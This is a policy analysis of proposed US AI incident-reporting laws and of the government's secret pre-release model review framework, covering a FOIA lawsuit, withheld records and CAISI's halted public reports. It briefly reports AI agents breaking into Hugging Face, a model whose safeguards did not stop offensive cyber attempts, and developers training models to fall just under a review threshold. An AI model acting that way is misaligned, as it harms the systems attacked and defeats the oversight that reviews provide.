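The FRONTIER Act would be slow in this case because its 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents, and a successful test is not an incident if the model stayed under control and nobody stole it. The developer could wait to report the result until its next quarterly summary. An evaluator might report it earlier, but only after learning of the result and deciding that it undermined an earlier assessment. The AI Incident Reporting Act would get the warning to the Commerce Department about 12 weeks sooner, if the department had set its thresholds to include unreleased models.

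None of the three designs guarantees that anyone warns the people who run power grids or hospitals. Moran's bill lets Commerce pass a report to other agencies but does not require it to. The Forum's members could strengthen their own models' safeguards, but that would not repair a hospital's network. O'Brien's clearinghouse would handle this case best, because its job is to find somebody who can act. The network operators would need to know what kinds of weakness the model exploited, but not its name, training method or release date, so the clearinghouse could leave those out.

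The FRONTIER Act would let a developer that shared its model early with selected operators postpone the public report while those operators were bound to secrecy for security reasons. The developer would have to give the report to the under secretary first, or at the same time. This provision suits the trusted-partner system, since an early public report would alert attackers while the partners were still making repairs.

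### Weighing the main choices

Voluntary reporting is easier to start and can collect more candid information. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents. But an AI developer, unlike a pilot, currently risks little by staying silent about a capability, and a voluntary system collects nothing from a company that declines to join. The case for mandatory reporting is therefore strongest for a short list of grave findings that every developer would have to report, with near misses and early suspicions left to voluntary channels. Moran's bill would require companies to report near misses too. That might produce better data, but companies will disagree about when harm was avoided by luck, and the most careful ones may report the most.

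The number of bodies that receive reports matters as much as the duty to report. The FRONTIER Act could send copies to dozens of state attorneys general, which would give thieves more places to steal them from. A single recipient is easier to secure but may lack the knowledge or authority to respond. O'Brien's design addresses this by having one body receive everything and forward only what each defender needs. Kolt suggests sending findings directly to specialist agencies. This would be faster in an obvious case, such as a hacking test, but a developer might choose the wrong agency for an unfamiliar capability.

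Lists of reportable events have to be precise enough to follow. In interviews with O'Brien and colleagues, many experts independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies afraid of penalties may then report everything, making serious cases hard to find, while companies unsure of their legal protection may report too little. A fixed list can be too narrow. In the March example, the FRONTIER Act's list is fairly clear but leaves out the capability itself. A result on an agreed test could be a clear trigger for reporting, with a general clause for dangers that have no test yet. Commerce would have to update the test often, because models improve quickly and developers could train for it.

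Thresholds for deciding which companies must report raise a similar problem. The FRONTIER Act sets its thresholds in compute and money, and officials can raise them but not lower them. If training came to need less compute, a dangerous model could fall below the compute threshold, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. A company that spends billions on research but has little revenue would also escape the duties that apply to large developers. Capability thresholds, which Moran's bill allows, would avoid both problems, though a company may not know it is covered until it has run the right tests.

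The hardest choice is how much immunity to grant. A company that expects its report to become evidence in a lawsuit will involve its lawyers before its engineers, and may write as little as the law allows. But full immunity could protect a company that behaved recklessly. Moran's bill limits this danger by letting prosecutors and regulators use the same facts if they get them independently. For instance, test logs that engineers made for their own work would remain available because they weren't created solely for the report. Under aviation's rules, pilots also lose their protection if they acted deliberately. The bill lacks this condition, and adding it would put little burden on honest developers.

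Developers may fear losing a launch more than a fine, and the FRONTIER Act offers them more protection against that loss. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would require written reasons, a hearing within 30 days if the company asked for one, and eventual court review. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The government could not use any other power to restrict a model on those grounds, so an export-control letter based on catastrophic risk would be unenforceable, though one based on fear of foreign spies might still stand. Neither bill combines these procedures with Moran's limits on using reports, but a law that did would give a company good reason to report the March finding promptly.

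## Who can check a government that receives secrets in confidence?

Any confidential reporting system gives officials information that the public lacks, so outsiders have to trust them to use it fairly. The Trump administration has asked for even more trust by also keeping its own rules secret. It still hasn't published the framework under Executive Order 14409, which gives officials up to 30 days with a powerful model before its release.

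### The suit for the framework

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. Axios reported in early August 2026 that officials would keep a model in a high-security environment, log all access to it, and restrict even the developer's employees from using it during the review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) adds that officials told companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. If so, a review could begin after a company had used the model internally for months.

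An unnamed White House official told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Some companies did read the text. *Baffling* (Forlini, 2026) describes a meeting in Washington on 4 August at which several large technology companies reviewed what she calls the current draft.

Three days later Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that had sent Anthropic the June export-control letter. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for records showing the framework's text, the companies involved and the framework's legal authority, and for the equivalent records on GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

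The group asked the agencies to expedite its requests, but they did not. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), ONCD said it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not acknowledge the requests within ten days, and the science office asked the group to submit its request another way.

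ONCD's excuse has some basis. The office proposed its first FOIA rules only in March, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), and it reported a backlog of 144 requests for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). But it processed 110 requests that quarter and received only 13, and finding a document that officials had finished the week before should not take long.

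Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the agencies to hand over the records by the end of the month. It stressed in its complaint that it was not asking for the classified benchmark or the threshold score.

According to Bot Mutiny, the two sides agreed in a joint status report of 15 September to narrow the request to the framework's text, the terms that AI companies had received for GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The group no longer asked which developers were taking part.

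On 30 October ONCD answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal "despite" the September agreement. Agreements in FOIA cases usually set what an agency will search for and by when, but still let it claim exemptions, so the refusal alone does not show that the government broke the agreement.

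### What the government withheld, and why

With its letter ONCD sent an index that describes each record without revealing its contents.

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
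| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

The government's claim for withholding the draft order is its strongest. The draft predates the signed order and includes a discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. Exemption 5 is meant to protect such papers. But the government also cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so the public still does not know what law, if any, officials rely on.

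The claims for withholding the framework itself are weaker. ONCD said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", although an official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may classify a document after someone requests it, but only if a senior official personally takes part in the decision or directs it. The government would also have to explain how companies were able to review the text on 4 August, since classified information is normally open only to people with clearances.

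For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat warnings and defensive measures, but a procedure written by officials is not obviously either one. Exemption 5 generally does not cover a finished policy that an agency is applying. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely as settled policy. If the framework was still a draft in August, the government has a better argument, though showing the draft to outside companies with their own interests would weaken that argument.

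The government claimed Exemption 4 only for the messages about trusted partners, on the grounds that the names come from confidential customer lists that developers gave ONCD for national security purposes. It did not claim the exemption for the framework, so it is not arguing that the rules contain any company's secrets.

That reason is sound for many of the names, which both rivals and hackers could use. But the messages also record government decisions. If a developer proposes 50 customers and officials approve 40, the list may be the developer's secret, but rejecting ten of them is a government decision. ONCD could black out the names and still release the dates, the number of partners and perhaps the kinds of organisation, but it said it could not separate anything from the exempt material.

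Even so, the index from the suit shows that officials were approving individual customers by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September. It lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. When Bot Mutiny reported on the letter on 6 November, it had found no court ruling on the government's claims.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

The public also learns less from government tests than it used to. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order. Commerce had also removed its web page about the May testing agreements, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

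Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked the commerce secretary in August to justify the halt. Khanna (2026) noted reports that CAISI had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study these problems and, "as appropriate", publish its findings.

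The halt was not complete. In July the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The study found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST later listed an evaluation of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and a draft guide for public comment. CAISI had stopped publishing assessments by November, according to the Associated Press report described earlier.

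The evaluations CAISI is known to have published after June concern Chinese models. Confidentiality could explain this, because American developers give CAISI access to unreleased models under agreements, whereas anyone can download the weights of many Chinese models. But in late 2024 CAISI's predecessor published joint reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both companies kept working with it, so confidential testing did not rule out publishing some results at that time.

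### Do the critics' arguments hold up?

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that they came from both left and right. They include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) helped lead the letter. The signatories accept that officials may have good reasons to withhold some portions, but ask for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

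The signatories argue that sharing a framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. So far the evidence for this is limited. The framework reportedly covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities, so it does not apply to most small companies, and a review can delay the large ones. *The Daily Signal's Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials were considering extending the framework to open models. The disadvantage would then become more serious, because small developers would face rules that their largest competitors had been able to study since August.

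Large developers can also learn about the threshold from decisions on their past models, which a newcomer that has never submitted one cannot do. Suppose a company's three successive models score 40, 55 and 70 on its own hacking test, and the NSA designates only the third as a covered frontier model. The company can infer that the threshold lies somewhere between 55 and 70 on that test. Publishing the procedure would not remove this advantage, but newcomers would at least know how to ask for a decision.

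Protect Democracy is more worried about favouritism, and fears that donations could affect how officials treat developers. Its FOIA request cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group also accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

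In August a federal judge ruled that government actions against Anthropic, including the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The ruling is a good reason to watch how officials use their discretion, but it did not concern the review framework, and nobody has published evidence that a donation or a grudge decided who became a trusted partner. To check for such bias, outsiders would need to compare how officials treated similar requests from different developers, and the withheld messages are probably the best record of that.

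The critics are largely right that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court because it knew what the Pentagon had done. A hospital that officials struck off a list of proposed trusted partners may never learn that it was on the list. Informal requests are also hard to challenge. When OpenAI limited its June launch at officials' request, it had little reason to sue, and a judge might have found no formal decision to review.

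Congress has only a limited ability to check the government here. A committee could subpoena the seven pages, but that normally needs the majority party's support, and individual members can only ask. In an August letter posted on the website of Adam Schiff, a California Democrat (U.S. Senate, 2026), a group of senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the administration's policy, with a classified annex if necessary. They also urged the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, called the decision not to publish "disappointing". Because she and her colleagues don't have the text, they have to write a law on pre-release testing without knowing exactly what the government already does.

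Secrecy also harms safety research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and METR each published a detailed account within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that researchers trying to prevent a repeat cannot tell whether the federal review tests for that kind of failure. They may duplicate the government's work, or assume that officials have covered a danger that nobody is testing for. No one can measure this harm while the framework is secret, but unlike most of the critics' other arguments, this one does not depend on officials acting in bad faith.

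### The case for secrecy

Officials have said little in public to defend their decision. The Daily Signal reports that the reasons are national security and the fact that the document is still evolving. The second reason is weak because agencies often publish drafts and revise them, as NIST did with its guide.

National security is a better reason for secrecy, at least for the benchmark. A developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold and avoid review. A hostile state could learn from the tests which abilities American officials consider most dangerous and which they do not measure. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential for a similar reason.

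The critics mostly accept this. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Executive Order 14409 similarly classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Knowing that officials must answer a developer within, say, ten days would not help anyone hack a power grid or evade a test.

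A second argument for secrecy is that companies tell officials more in confidence. Experience in banking and aviation supports this, as does the commercial value of customer lists. The argument justifies protecting what a developer submits, but not hiding the terms on which officials receive it. Publishing those terms might even encourage candour, because a developer's lawyers could see who will read a report, how long the agency will keep it and whether another agency can use it against the company.

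### Checks that would not expose the secrets

The simplest check is to publish the procedure and classify only the thresholds. The White House has done this for software flaws. Under its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government decides whether to tell software makers about flaws it has discovered or keep them secret for spying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued under FOIA in 2014 and obtained a redacted version of the rules. In 2017 the first Trump administration published a new charter that names the agencies involved, the factors they weigh and the steps for resolving disagreements, while the individual flaws stayed secret. A charter for AI reviews could also name the legal authority, the deadlines, the criteria for trusted partners and a way to contest a decision.

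Published rules would not show whether officials follow them, so the government could also release figures every six months on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took, and what share of each developer's proposed partners it approved. It could call the developers A, B and C, much as UK AISI used colours to hide the names of the models it tested. If officials approved 95% of A's proposed partners and 60% of B's, an investigator would have reason to check for favouritism, though B might have proposed riskier customers. Readers might still identify the developers because there are so few, so officials could delay the figures until the models had been on sale for several months.

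Congressional committees could examine information that even delayed figures leave out. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, and the intelligence committees have cleared staff and secure rooms. But secret briefings are a weak check if members cannot act on them. Before 2013 the intelligence committees knew that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of one of them, could warn only vaguely that the government was interpreting the law in secret. The public learned the facts from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorised the programme. A committee overseeing AI reviews would be more useful if the law also required officials to publish their legal reasoning.

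Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs who can read an agency's records and report to Congress, could check those records for favouritism. Commerce, the Treasury and the NSA each have one, but the White House science office and ONCD, which received the customer lists, do not. The October plan to have senior CAISI officials report to those two offices could therefore make more of the work harder for an inspector general to examine. The independence of inspectors general is also in doubt. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Congress could give the Commerce inspector general authority over the whole review process, including the White House's part in it.

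Someone outside the agency also has to test claims of secrecy. An interagency panel hears appeals from people who want classified documents released, and it has often ordered at least partial release. The panel cannot take a case that is already in court, as the framework's is, so the judge must decide that one. Congress amended FOIA in 1974 to let judges read classified records privately and decide whether officials classified them properly. Judges usually defer to officials on what would harm national security, but they can ask when a document was classified, who approved the decision, and whether some paragraphs merely describe a procedure. The framework is seven pages long, so a judge could read it in less than an hour.
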